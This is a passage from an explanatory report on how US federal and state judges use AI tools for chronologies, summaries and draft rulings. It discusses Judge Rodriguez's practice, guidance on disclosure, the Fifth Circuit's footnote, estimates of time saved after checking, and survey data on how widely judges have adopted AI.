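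Rodriguez's drafting seems to fit this advice. He makes the decision, and he avoids many of the novel questions that call for extreme caution by keeping to fields he knows well. But the advice to verify everything is demanding, because a ten-page order may contain 40 citations to the record and someone has to open all of them. The letter does not list drafting among the core functions, and without the full text outsiders can't tell whether the guidance covers it separately.

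The guidance is temporary and consists of what the Administrative Office calls "general, non-technical suggestions". This may explain why Rodriguez told Law360 months later that "no one's providing us any guidance". That was not literally true, but he may have meant that nobody had given judges binding standards or practical help with particular tools.

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offered judges a set of guidelines in February 2025. Rodriguez was one of its six authors. They wrote as members of an American Bar Association working group, but the guidelines represent only their own views. The local courts of Washington, D.C., went further in July 2025 with a policy that forbids users to delegate decisions to any AI tool and makes them responsible for checking what the tool produces, according to Murph (2026) in *Guardrails First*.

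In a speech on 27 October 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*), Grassley accepted that AI may have "some role in preliminary legal research". But he wanted every judge to adopt formal safeguards and warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem.

A year later, the judiciary had still not replaced the interim guidance. Judge Sidney Thomas, a federal appeals judge who leads its AI task force, gave an update after a September 2026 meeting of the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's national policy-making body. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the 24-member task force had identified more than 60 issues, from information security to ethics training. It had made 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance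 for judges, and expected to present more within a year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference.

Thomas was optimistic about the technology. His examples were mostly clerical. The Ninth Circuit uses AI to turn handwritten appeals into readable text, and three appeals courts use it to check whether filings meet their formatting and procedural rules. These uses are much easier to defend than using it to draft an opinion, because court staff can ask a party to fix and resubmit a document.

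### Whether judges must tell the parties

No national rule requires federal judges to disclose AI use to the parties. The interim guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose it and to whom. Rodriguez has discussed his practice in interviews, but a party who reads that he "sometimes" drafts with AI can't tell whether he did so in a particular case.

Lawyers can face stricter rules. Grassley praised Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York for requiring attorneys to disclose any AI use and certify that they have personally checked the filing. He encouraged judges to hold themselves to the same standard.

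Some state courts have considered whether judges should disclose AI use. Reuters (2025) described a California proposal that would require judges and staff to disclose it if AI generated the entire final version of a work they gave the public. A judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose anything. In *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, the Spanish version of the CalMatters report on the Learned Hand tests, Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) tell readers in the headline that they won't know whether the tool is reviewing their case.

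There are reasonable arguments against a broad duty to disclose. Judges have never had to reveal which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and their discussions with clerks are confidential. The parties would also learn little from a general notice. Neals pointed out that ordinary research tools now have AI built in and that users can't avoid it, so an honest judge might have to put the notice on nearly every order.

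The comparison with clerks is weaker when the tool has supplied the facts. A party who knew that it had would have a reason to check each quotation, and might find an error before the time to challenge it ran out. But a judge could protect the parties better by showing them the draft. Some judges already issue a tentative ruling before a hearing for the lawyers to argue about. In the invented case, the worker's lawyer would see at once that the draft had left out the sentence about head office, whether a person or the tool had written the draft.

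### The Fifth Circuit's footnote

On 12 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed Rodriguez's ruling on the canvassing restriction in the voting-rights case. Jones (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, mainly criticized Rodriguez for striking down the provision before it took effect, relying on hypothetical cases such as a volunteer who receives a glass of water.

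A challenge to a law as written, before anyone has enforced it, is hard to win. Jones held that the plaintiffs had to show the provision was vague in all its applications. To win on free speech, they had to show it had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Rodriguez had accepted that Texas could use the law to stop paid partisans from haranguing voters as they fill out mail ballots. The panel also held that sovereign immunity, which protects states from many lawsuits, barred his injunction against state officials.

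Two state officials, Keith Ingram and Jonathan White, had given different answers about whether bus fare for volunteers would count as illegal compensation. Rodriguez treated their disagreement as strong evidence that the law was vague. Jones held that doubt about borderline cases was not enough. Merlin's findings of fact later included testimony from the same two officials about unclear terms. But the panel's objection was about how much such confusion matters in law, so better evidence of it would not have answered the objection.

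Jones added a footnote about AI to a sentence criticising "shoddy hypothetical analysis". She noted that Rodriguez had told The Wall Street Journal, in an article of 6 January 2026, that he used AI as an "adjunct" to his work on a Texas election law case. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," Jones wrote. She quoted Grassley's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

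*Judging AI*, Rodriguez's own article, indicates that the ruling the panel reversed did not start as an AI draft. The article names the case and cites the ruling, and his drafting experiment concerned the same provision that the panel was reviewing. But he wrote that he ran the experiment only after publishing the ruling. Bloomberg Government had reported the same sequence ten weeks before the footnote. The account is Rodriguez's own, but he gave it before the appeals court raised the issue.

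His chambers did use AI in the case, however. As it began researching and drafting findings, it used Merlin's search software to find exhibits and testimony, and he used the software's summary of curbside voting to locate evidence. The drafting requests are the only uses he says came after the ruling. "Adjunct" is therefore a fair word for what he did. Nothing in the public record suggests that AI produced the hypotheticals Jones disliked.

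Jones's point about perception is stronger than her suggestion about this case. The three judges reviewing the ruling knew that Rodriguez had used AI in an election case but could not tell whether this was that case. A losing party with no lawyer would have even less chance of finding out. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, made a similar point to Axios in July 2026, saying that AI could be very valuable to the federal judiciary but could also undermine public confidence when that confidence is already at a historic low.

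The footnote probably added to the problem it describes. Jones attached it to a sentence about shoddy analysis, which invited readers to connect the two, but she offered no evidence of a connection.

David Horrigan defended Rodriguez in a Legaltech News article, which eDiscovery Today summarises in *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge*. The insult in that headline is the blog's own. Both writers disclose that they know Rodriguez professionally. Horrigan points out that the Journal article Jones cited also reported that Rodriguez always makes the final decision himself. It described his team's ten months of work on the election case before he gave the same evidence to an AI tool. Horrigan asks how Jones could reasonably have concluded that Rodriguez had outsourced his judgment.

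He is right about the order of events, and the article that Jones cited should have made her more careful. His other main argument, that Rodriguez is a leading scholar of AI and law, is less useful. Expertise makes a judge more likely to use the tools well, but the public can't tell from it what happened in a particular case. Jones also warned only against appearing to outsource judgment and didn't accuse Rodriguez of doing so. Her warning became more relevant about six weeks later, when Rodriguez told Wu that he now drafts some of his rulings with AI.

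### What a litigant can do about an error

The quickest remedy is to tell the judge. CorMedix's lawyer wrote a letter and Mississippi's lawyers filed a motion, and both judges acted within days. This was also the practical route, because a party usually can't immediately appeal a temporary restraining order or a refusal to dismiss a case. After a final judgment in a federal civil case, a party generally has 28 days to ask the judge to change it.

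An appeal is slower, and the appeals court considers whether the ruling was wrong, not who or what drafted it. The chance of correcting an AI error depends on the kind of error. Jones set out the usual standards for a case tried without a jury, under which the appeals court considers legal questions afresh but overturns a finding of fact only for clear error. If an AI draft misstates a precedent, the appeals judges can apply the law correctly. But if the draft gives too much weight to one witness in a finding of fact, the judges may let that finding stand because some evidence supports it.

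Appeals courts also review summary judgment afresh, so the worker in the invented case could point to the sentence about head office and argue that the 300 days had not begun on 3 March. But the worker's lawyer should have raised that argument before the trial judge, because appeals courts usually refuse to consider new ones.

Suing a judge for damages over the use of AI in a ruling is very unlikely to work. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports on *Phillips v. Parlade*, an August 2026 decision by Judge Gloria Navarro of the federal court in Nevada. Phillips claimed that a state judge had handed the whole decision in his case to AI. He argued that the order was not a judicial act and fell outside the state judge's jurisdiction, which would have removed her immunity from suit.

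Navarro rejected both arguments. Judges are generally immune even when they make mistakes, act with malice or exceed their authority, and ruling on a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it. If immunity covers a judge who allegedly let AI decide everything, it would almost certainly cover one who made the decision and used AI to draft the ruling.

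Litigants therefore have to notice the error and report it in time. Grassley observed that the parties in both cases with faulty orders had good lawyers, and he feared that the truth might never have come out if one side had been poor or had no lawyer. Thomas said that litigants without lawyers filed 49 percent of the Ninth Circuit's appeals the previous year. They may not be able to tell whether a precedent is real, but they know what they said and who testified, so they can at least check the order's account of the facts.

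## How much time is saved once the output is checked

Rodriguez estimated that a chronology would take a law clerk 30 to 60 minutes by hand. The net saving is that time minus the time someone spends uploading the filings, writing the request and checking the result.

### A worked illustration

Apart from Rodriguez's estimate, the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose a chronology has 40 entries, and a clerk needs 30 seconds to open each citation and compare it with the entry. Checking then takes 20 minutes, which reduces the saving to 10 to 40 minutes per hearing, before subtracting upload time. Over 200 hearings a year, the saving falls from 100 to 200 hours before checking to about 33 to 133 hours after it, or roughly one to three working weeks for one clerk.

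The result depends heavily on the assumption that each entry takes 30 seconds to check. At 45 seconds an entry, checking takes half an hour and cancels the saving at the low end of Rodriguez's estimate. At 90 seconds, it cancels the saving at the high end too.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study that timed a similar kind of checking. Two legally trained employees needed 148 seconds to review each one-sentence AI summary of a complaint, or 83 seconds when the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary. At 83 seconds each, 40 entries would take 55 minutes. Comparing a summary with a whole complaint is harder than comparing a date with one page, so 30 seconds per entry is plausible if the tool links to the exact page and line, but much too short if the citation gives only the name of a 200-page deposition.

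A clerk can save time by checking only some of the entries, but the risk of missing errors rises quickly. If 2 of the 40 entries are wrong and the clerk checks 10 at random, the chance of finding neither error is about 56 percent (30/40 × 29/39).

| Check | Checking time | Net saving per hearing, before upload time | Net saving over 200 hearings | Chance of finding neither wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
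| None | 0 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 100–200 hours | 100% |
| 10 random entries | 5 minutes | 25–55 minutes | 83–183 hours | 56% |
| 20 random entries | 10 minutes | 20–50 minutes | 67–167 hours | 24% |
| All 40 entries | 20 minutes | 10–40 minutes | 33–133 hours | 0%, if the clerk recognises each error |

The clerk would have to check 31 entries to get the chance of missing both errors below 5 percent, and that would save less than five minutes compared with checking them all. If time is short, it is better to check the entries that could change the ruling. In the invented Texas case, those are the letter of 3 March, the last day at work and the EEOC charge.

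Random checks are more useful over a year than in a single case. Checking ten entries at each of 200 hearings covers 2,000 entries, enough to give chambers a good idea of how often its tool gets an entry wrong.

None of these checks can reveal an event that the tool left out, so someone has to go back to the filings to find it. Skimming 300 pages at ten seconds a page takes 50 minutes. Adding the 20 minutes for the citations brings the total to 70 minutes, which is longer than Rodriguez's highest estimate for doing the whole job by hand. Comparing the chronology with each side's statement of facts is faster. If that takes ten minutes, the net saving falls to between zero and 30 minutes.

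A clerk who builds a chronology opens the documents along the way, so the 30 to 60 minutes already include a look at each source. That is why a judge might accept a clerk's chronology as it stands but still need to check a program's, even though lawyers missed as many of the expected items as the best tool did in the Vals AI test.

An uncaught error can also take time to fix later. Suppose a wrong date gets into an order, and chambers spends 20 hours withdrawing and rewriting it. That would cancel out the net time saved on 30 hearings at 40 minutes each, or on 120 hearings at 10 minutes each.

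### How many hearings the saving applies to

The 200 hearings are an assumption too, because the federal courts' caseload tables don't count hearings on civil motions. They do show how busy Rodriguez's district is. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the Western District of Texas received 21,368 filings in the year to 30 June 2026, 44 percent more than the year before. A filing in these tables is a new matter, such as a civil suit or a felony defendant, not a document.

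The district has 13 judgeships, so each had an average of 1,644 new matters. These included 892 civil cases, 644 felony defendants and 108 hearings on supervised release, the period of monitoring that can follow a prison sentence. Each judgeship also averaged 991 pending cases and 20 completed trials. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* (2026), which also covers the other circuits, shows that no other district in the Fifth Circuit had as many filings per judgeship. The Southern District of Texas was second with 1,269.

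With that workload, saving even ten minutes a hearing is worthwhile. Multiplying that saving by 1,644 would overstate the total, though, because many of these matters never need a long chronology. Civil filings per judgeship rose from 381 to 892 in one year, and well over half of the district's civil filings were prisoner petitions. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) ranks the district sixth in the country for its rate of civil filings, up from 50th a year earlier.

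A prisoner's petition may depend on a few dates in a short file, while an age discrimination suit can involve thousands of lines of testimony. The courts try to account for such differences by weighting each case by how much of a judge's time its type usually takes. The district's weighted figure is 1,063 cases per judgeship, which is still very high. If only 50 hearings a year involved a file large enough for a 40-entry chronology, the net saving in the illustration would be 8 to 33 hours.

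AI also creates work for judges. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one judge complained that people without lawyers now use AI to write long pleadings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, which "multiplies the amount of work" for the judge and the clerks. Reading these filings could take up the time that chambers save by using AI to prepare a chronology in another case.

### Trials that timed legal work

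Several randomised trials have compared legal work with and without AI. All the participants were law students, and none of the tasks was a chronology, but the trials measured time instead of asking people to guess it.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an experiment in which some students used GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. They worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most. Fast and slow students saved about the same number of minutes, so the tool may also help a judge's quick clerks.

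Newer tools did better on quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two products from 2024, Vincent AI and OpenAI's o1-preview, and both improved the students' work. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, while o1-preview is an early model that reasons through a problem before answering. Productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks, with especially strong results for analysing complaints, a task similar to Rodriguez's summaries of claims.

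If the whole gain came from speed, a 50 percent rise in productivity would cut an hour's work to 40 minutes, and a 130 percent rise would cut it to 26. That would save 20 to 34 minutes, less than the 40 minutes saved in the illustration of a one-hour chronology. The saving would be smaller if some of the gain came from better work.

A third trial came closer to measuring a net saving. In autumn 2025, four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 students five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and up to 75 minutes to write a memo on the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these students were told to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, and then read the sources to check it. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who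 used Gemini finished sooner than the other group and wrote memos that were 50 to 70 percent better.

This is good evidence that AI can save time even when the user has to check its output, although some students may have checked less carefully than they were told to. The students also had only five sources, far fewer than a summary judgment file contains, and they had to explain a legal rule rather than find every relevant event.

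AI output does not always save time. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students to find passages in complaints and judge how good the complaints were. AI highlighting made the students about 30 percent faster with no measured loss in the quality of their work, but a one-sentence AI summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students who got both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI products.

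The finding suggests that a judge who must read the documents anyway may gain more from software that marks the relevant lines in a deposition than from a summary that adds to the reading. However, the summaries in the trial were very short, and a chronology contains much more information.

### What courts have measured

The courts in Wu's article were still finding out how much time AI saves. Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge, called the preliminary results of his court's test "very positive" but gave no figures. He said that starting from a draft always takes less time than starting from scratch. The Los Angeles court's year-long test of the AI tool Learned Hand began in March 2026, so full results were not due before 2027.

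Rodriguez claims much larger time savings for drafting, based on his experiment with the voting-rights case. He told Bloomberg Government that chambers could get a draft, check it and issue a ruling in two months "instead of 10 months".

The two months are a forecast, whereas the ten months are what actually happened. Rodriguez already knew the case when he ran the experiment, and the AI findings he later published covered one section of the election law. Checking findings on about two dozen provisions against 5,000 pages of testimony could take most of the two months. Still, even half the predicted saving would matter far more to the parties than an hour saved on a chronology, because they would get their ruling months earlier.

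A judge could measure the smaller saving without waiting for a formal study. Before each of the next 20 hearings with large files, chambers could toss a coin to decide whether a clerk builds the chronology by hand or with the tool, then record the minutes spent, including time spent on corrections. The results would show whether the net saving is nearer to 10 minutes or 40, though 20 hearings would be too few to settle the matter.

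### Whose time it is, and what the clerk learns

The AI may save the clerks time but take up the judge's. Rodriguez told Wu about his clerks' time, but the chronology comes back to him for review. If he checked all 40 entries himself for each of 200 hearings a year, he would spend about 67 hours to save his clerks 100 to 200 hours. That could be a poor trade, since chambers has only one judge. If a clerk does the checking, it takes none of the judge's time.

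Wu reports that some judges and court administrators see the greatest need in courts where judges have no clerks. A judge there might never have had time to make a chronology, so the tool would improve the judge's preparation but might not shorten the working day.

A clerk who builds a chronology also learns the case during the hour that Rodriguez described as wasted. In the invented example, the clerk would open the letter of 3 March to get its date and might notice the sentence about head office approval. That clerk can answer when the judge asks about the dismissal just before the hearing, while a clerk who has seen only the finished list may not know the sentence exists.

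Some judges in the survey worried that these skills will weaken over time. One feared "a sea change of atrophying judicial skills" if AI replaces legal research and analysis. Another wrote that judges and clerks "need a diet of research and analysis". A third, whose spouse teaches, pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030.

The usual argument that AI frees clerks for harder work holds only if they spend the saved time on that work. Putting dates in order is among the less demanding parts of a clerk's job, and an hour spent on a difficult legal question may teach more. But in a district with 991 pending cases per judgeship, the hour may go to the next chronology, which would help waiting parties but not the clerk's education.

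The Minnesota trial gives the reply some support. After the first memo, every student applied the rule to new facts without AI. Those who had used Gemini did better, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse because they would have thought less about the sources. Schwarcz attributes this to their better first memos, because the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of those memos.

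In the last stage, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their work with AI, and some of the strongest memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their writing less precise, though he calls this speculation. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a review by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, quotes the study's advice to avoid AI when tired or under artificially tight deadlines. A clerk with 40 citations to check on the evening before a hearing may be both tired and under such a deadline.

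The students who learned from AI were also told to read the sources. For a clerk, the nearest equivalent is the full check, opening every cited document. Checking only ten entries therefore saves 15 minutes but reduces the clerk's knowledge of the case as well as accuracy.

The trial lasted three hours, and Schwarcz says there are still no data on how years of AI use affect a lawyer's skills. He thinks law students should develop core skills before relying on the tools. A judge could apply the same idea by having each new clerk build their first ten chronologies by hand, which would take five to ten hours by Rodriguez's estimate.

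## How common this way of working is among federal judges

Most federal judges do not prepare for hearings the way Rodriguez does. The best evidence is the December 2025 survey he co-wrote. More than 60 percent of the judges who answered had used an AI tool in their work at least once, but only 5.5 percent said they used AI to make chronologies.

### The Northwestern survey

Jaitley and colleagues compiled a list of 1,738 active federal judges. It included district judges like Rodriguez, as well as appeals judges, bankruptcy judges and magistrate judges, whom district courts appoint to handle much of the work before trial. It left out judges on senior status, who are semi-retired, though many still hear cases.

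The researchers randomly selected 502 judges, about 29 percent of each type, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire. By 19 December, 112 had responded, a rate of 22.3 percent. Four of them replied by email that they did not use AI at work and answered no other questions.

Rodriguez promotes these tools and collaborated on the survey, so readers may wonder whether he influenced it. Only the Northwestern University researchers saw the raw responses. They gave Rodriguez and the other collaborators totals and comments that did not identify the judges.

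Of the 112 judges surveyed, 22.4 percent used at least one of the 12 listed AI tools daily (5.4 percent) or weekly (17.0 percent). Another 19.6 percent used one monthly, and 19.6 percent rarely used one. The remaining 38.4 percent had never used any of them at work.

| Type of judge | Asked | Answered | Response rate | Use AI weekly or daily | Never use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 10 (32.2%) | 11 (35.5%) |
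| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 7 (21.9%) | 12 (37.5%) |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 6 (13.9%) | 20 (46.5%) |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | 25 (22.4%) | 43 (38.4%) |

The user counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and those for appeals judges by subtraction. The preprint's discussion of limitations swaps the response rates for magistrate and district judges, but the rates above match the number of responses.

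District judges are the fairest comparison for Rodriguez, and they used AI least often. Only six of the 43 (13.9 percent) used any listed tool weekly or daily, for any purpose. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 percent, even if these judges were typical of all district judges.

Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, at 38.4 percent, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6 percent. About 13 percent of judges used Westlaw's tools at least weekly, compared with 4.5 percent for ChatGPT. Only one judge reported using Claude, and that judge used it rarely.

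### Rodriguez's routine, task by task

Of the judges surveyed, 110 also answered a question about what they used AI for. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives the exact figures for chronologies and summaries from the survey's charts. The table compares the judges' answers with what Rodriguez described to Wu.

| Task | Rodriguez, as Wu reports | Judges who use AI for it |
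|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Not mentioned | 30.0% (33 judges) |
| Reviewing documents | Searches the evidence for relevant statements | 15.5% (17) |
| Summarising text or audio | Gets a summary of each side's claims | 7.3% (8) |
| Making chronologies | Usually his first step | 5.5% (6) |
| Preparing questions for a hearing | Sometimes | 4.5–9.1% (5–10) |
| Drafting documents filed in a case | Sometimes, after deciding | 1.8% (2) |

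The researchers grouped hearing questions with using AI to "inform decisions" or "make decisions", and 12 judges chose at least one of the three. At most seven chose one or both of the other two, so at least five must have chosen hearing questions. No more than ten did, because the task was chosen by fewer than 10 percent of the judges surveyed.

Legal research is the most common use, and the only task in the table that Wu does not report for Rodriguez. The 60 percent includes both judges who ask Westlaw for cases on a point of law and judges who upload the whole file and ask what happened, although these uses are quite different.

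Some judges may do similar work to Rodriguez but describe it differently. A judge who asks a tool for the main events in a deposition might tick "review documents" and not "prepare case timelines". The researchers therefore also counted judges who reported at least one of reviewing, summarising or analysing documents or making timelines, and the total was 31.8 percent. That is a generous estimate of how many do anything like his preparation. The 5.5 percent who reported making timelines is a stricter estimate, based on a task closer to what he does first.

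Rodriguez also uses AI for more tasks than most judges. He described at least five to Wu, while about half of the 110 judges reported none and another quarter reported only one. Nine judges, or 8.2 percent, reported four or more.

At most two of the 110 judges could have followed Rodriguez's whole routine, because only two used AI to draft documents filed in cases. Rodriguez may not have been following all of it during the survey either, since he told Wu that he drafted rulings with AI about three months after the survey closed.

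The survey provides less information about clerks' use of AI. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves for nearly every task, including legal research, where the figure for others was 39.8 percent. The two exceptions were preparing hearing questions and making decisions. But several judges did not know whether their staff used AI, so a judge who never uses a chatbot could still be reading a chronology that a clerk made with one.

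### What "more than 60 percent" means

Northwestern University attributed the figure to the judges who responded, but news reports have often applied it to all federal judges. Bloomberg Law ran the headline *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), and Law360 wrote in June that more than half the federal judges in the country were at least experimenting with AI. That may be true, but the survey can't establish it without an assumption about the judges who did not answer.

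The 60 percent represents 69 judges. The researchers asked 502, and 390 did not reply. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of those 390 had used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. If the judges who did not reply used AI at half the rate of those who did, the overall rate would be about 38 percent, and it would be wrong to say that most federal judges use AI.

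The researchers give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which accounts for the chance that a random draw of judges includes unusually many AI users or non-users. Users may also have been more willing than non-users to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and the margin doesn't account for that.

The survey could also be biased in the other direction, toward undercounting AI use. It went out less than two months after Judges Wingate and Neals explained their faulty orders to the Senate, and some judges who used AI may have preferred to keep quiet about it, even with a promise of confidentiality. Jaitley and colleagues mention both possible biases and don't claim to know which is stronger. Researchers could check by telephoning 50 of the judges who did not reply and asking each a single question about AI use.

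The mix of judges who answered is a smaller problem. Weighting each type of judge by its true share of the bench changes the totals by less than two percentage points, even though bankruptcy judges were the most likely to answer and the most likely to use AI every week. However, the adjustment relies on only six appeals judges.

The survey's bigger limitation is that it did not define AI, and its list of tools leaves out Merlin, Clearbrief and Learned Hand, the products closest to Rodriguez's way of working. Judges could name other tools in a separate question, but only four answered it, and none named these three. A judge who used only Clearbrief could therefore have been counted among the 38.4 percent who "never" use AI.

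The count of users includes some judges who use AI very little. One judge wrote, "I occasionally do a Google search and look at Gemini when it pops up." Another used ChatGPT to understand the technology but not for work.

On the survey's question about tasks, 51 percent of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed tools at work, including three who did so weekly. The researchers suggest that these judges made a mistake or used AI too seldom to think of it. Some may also not have thought of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. A writer could therefore cite the same survey to say "most judges use AI" or "about half don't", depending on the question.

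The answers also date from December 2025, and use has probably grown since, as the tools have improved and more courts have approved them.

### Training and rules in chambers

Most of the judges had received no training from their courts. About 45 percent said court administrators had not provided any, and another 15.7 percent weren't sure. Among the 38.9 percent who remembered an offer, nearly three-quarters attended, so lack of interest does not seem to be the main obstacle.

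Only 16.7 percent of district judges had attended any AI training, compared with 40.0 percent of magistrate judges and 36.7 percent of bankruptcy judges. Rodriguez recommends a free online course from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit. He told Law360 that it covers the basics and the ethics and was "sort of helpful" for judges new to the subject.

Judges' personal use of AI may also affect how much they use it in chambers. Thirty-eight percent used AI at least weekly in their private lives, and those judges tended to use it more at work. One in five judges used it in neither setting.

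The survey found no typical policy on staff use of AI. A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, including 7.4 percent who encouraged it. A fifth formally banned it, and 17.6 percent discouraged it without banning it. Another 24.1 percent had no official policy. Formal bans were about as common among district judges (26.2 percent) as among magistrate judges (26.7 percent), but much rarer among bankruptcy judges (6.7 percent).

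Chambers in different categories may have quite similar rules in practice. One judge who encouraged AI also had "a firm policy" against using it to generate the content of orders, while another who formally banned it still let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research.

A few judges described work like Rodriguez's. One who permitted AI wrote that chambers "mainly used" it "to summarize lengthy documents and establish timelines". Another, who was very optimistic about AI, thought it could help with chronologies, findings of fact and short routine orders. A third expected it to save time on first drafts of timelines and summaries of large volumes of exhibits. The second and third judges' comments don't show that they had tried it.

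Some judges who refused to use AI had considered it seriously. One let law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, then banned it for case research and decisions after the whole team agreed that the risks for those purposes outweighed the benefits. Another warned staff that they would probably lose their jobs if they used AI, but was open to changing the rule if the team received training.

A judge who was neutral about AI's potential raised the objection most relevant to Rodriguez's routine, that AI should be "at most a research aid" and never a shortcut for a full review of the record. Rodriguez would presumably agree that AI shouldn't replace that review, since he says he does his own preparation. They differ over whether a judge can safely start with an AI summary and read the record afterwards.

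Overall, about 44 percent of the judges were optimistic about AI in the judiciary and 42 percent were concerned. Among district judges, 47.6 percent were concerned and 40.5 percent were optimistic. Among magistrate judges, 46.7 percent were optimistic and 30 percent were concerned.

### Other federal judges

Reports from 2026 show that other judges use AI too, but most of these reports concern judges who had already chosen to use it. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. Its example was Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in the Middle District of Florida, who had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up. Porcelli called himself "a little bit of a power user compared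 to others", which suggests he did not consider his use typical.

Alan Albright, another judge in Rodriguez's district, writes in *Judges On AI* that AI could help a court organise its materials for hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for the disputed issues.

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts, draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI in their work, according to Law360, but the researchers had identified them as early adopters, so this can't be read as an adoption rate. The judges found AI most helpful for administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches. Only some used it to summarise long filings, as Rodriguez does.

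Fewer than one in ten of the judges in the Northwestern survey reported using AI either to summarise documents or to list questions for oral argument. Law360 describes both uses as common in courts, which may be true among judges who have adopted AI. Michael Navin, who studies legal AI at the National Center for State Courts, said in *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that "AI adoption is real, but it's early" and that he did not sense "an overwhelming use of AI by judges".

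### State courts

State courts hear far more cases than federal courts and employ most American judges. Some state courts have done more than the federal judiciary to give staff a common AI tool, but their figures rarely show how many judges use AI to prepare for hearings.

New Jersey's internal tool is designed for uploading documents and asking questions about them, which is close to what Rodriguez does. But the count of more than 2,000 users doesn't separate judges from staff. The New Jersey Judiciary adopted principles in 2024 that allow judges and staff to use AI only for select purposes, such as "preliminary gathering and organization of information". A chronology would fit that description well, but a search for the weak points in a plaintiff's argument would be harder to justify.

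New York restricts judges and staff to approved AI products and requires training. The courts adopted this interim policy in October 2025, and more than 200 judges and employees completed a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Yet in June 2026 Navin told Law360 that his organisation knew of no state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judges. He may have meant training for every judge, whether or not they use AI.

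Most California trial courts now have policies on generative AI, but far fewer reported using it. Of the 51 courts that responded to CalMatters, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. The Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand involves only six judges, and a spokesperson said in the spring that the court was "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool".

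The Los Angeles contract allows later tests in criminal, family and probate cases, which worries some judges there. At a luncheon, two colleagues suggested that the tool could one day help assess petitions from prisoners who say racial bias affected their convictions or sentences. One judge who attended told CalMatters, on condition of anonymity, that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says it has not begun any such use, and its executive officer said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court had evaluated it.

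Informal use may be spreading faster. Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Campos polled fellow judges in San Diego and found that some used ChatGPT and Claude to check child support calculations and do quick legal research. Campos estimated that only 10 to 12 percent responded, so her poll is even weaker evidence of overall use than the Northwestern survey.

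The newest survey, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), came out in August. About half of the state judges and law clerks surveyed used AI for legal research, compared with 30.0 percent of the federal judges in December and 39.8 percent of their staff. The gap could reflect eight months of growth, a real difference between state and federal courts, or differences in who answered. The result for judges and clerks comes from fewer than 116 people, because the 116 participants also included administrators and IT workers. Another reason for caution is that Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools.

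The vast majority of participants used AI at work, mostly through public services such as ChatGPT. But more than seven in ten said their court had not built AI into its operations and had no plans to do so within a year. Only 39 percent said their court offered training. One judge who had lost a law clerk to funding problems was using AI to transcribe hearings and compare material with case law and statutes. Rodriguez still has clerks who can check a chronology, but this judge may have to check one alone.
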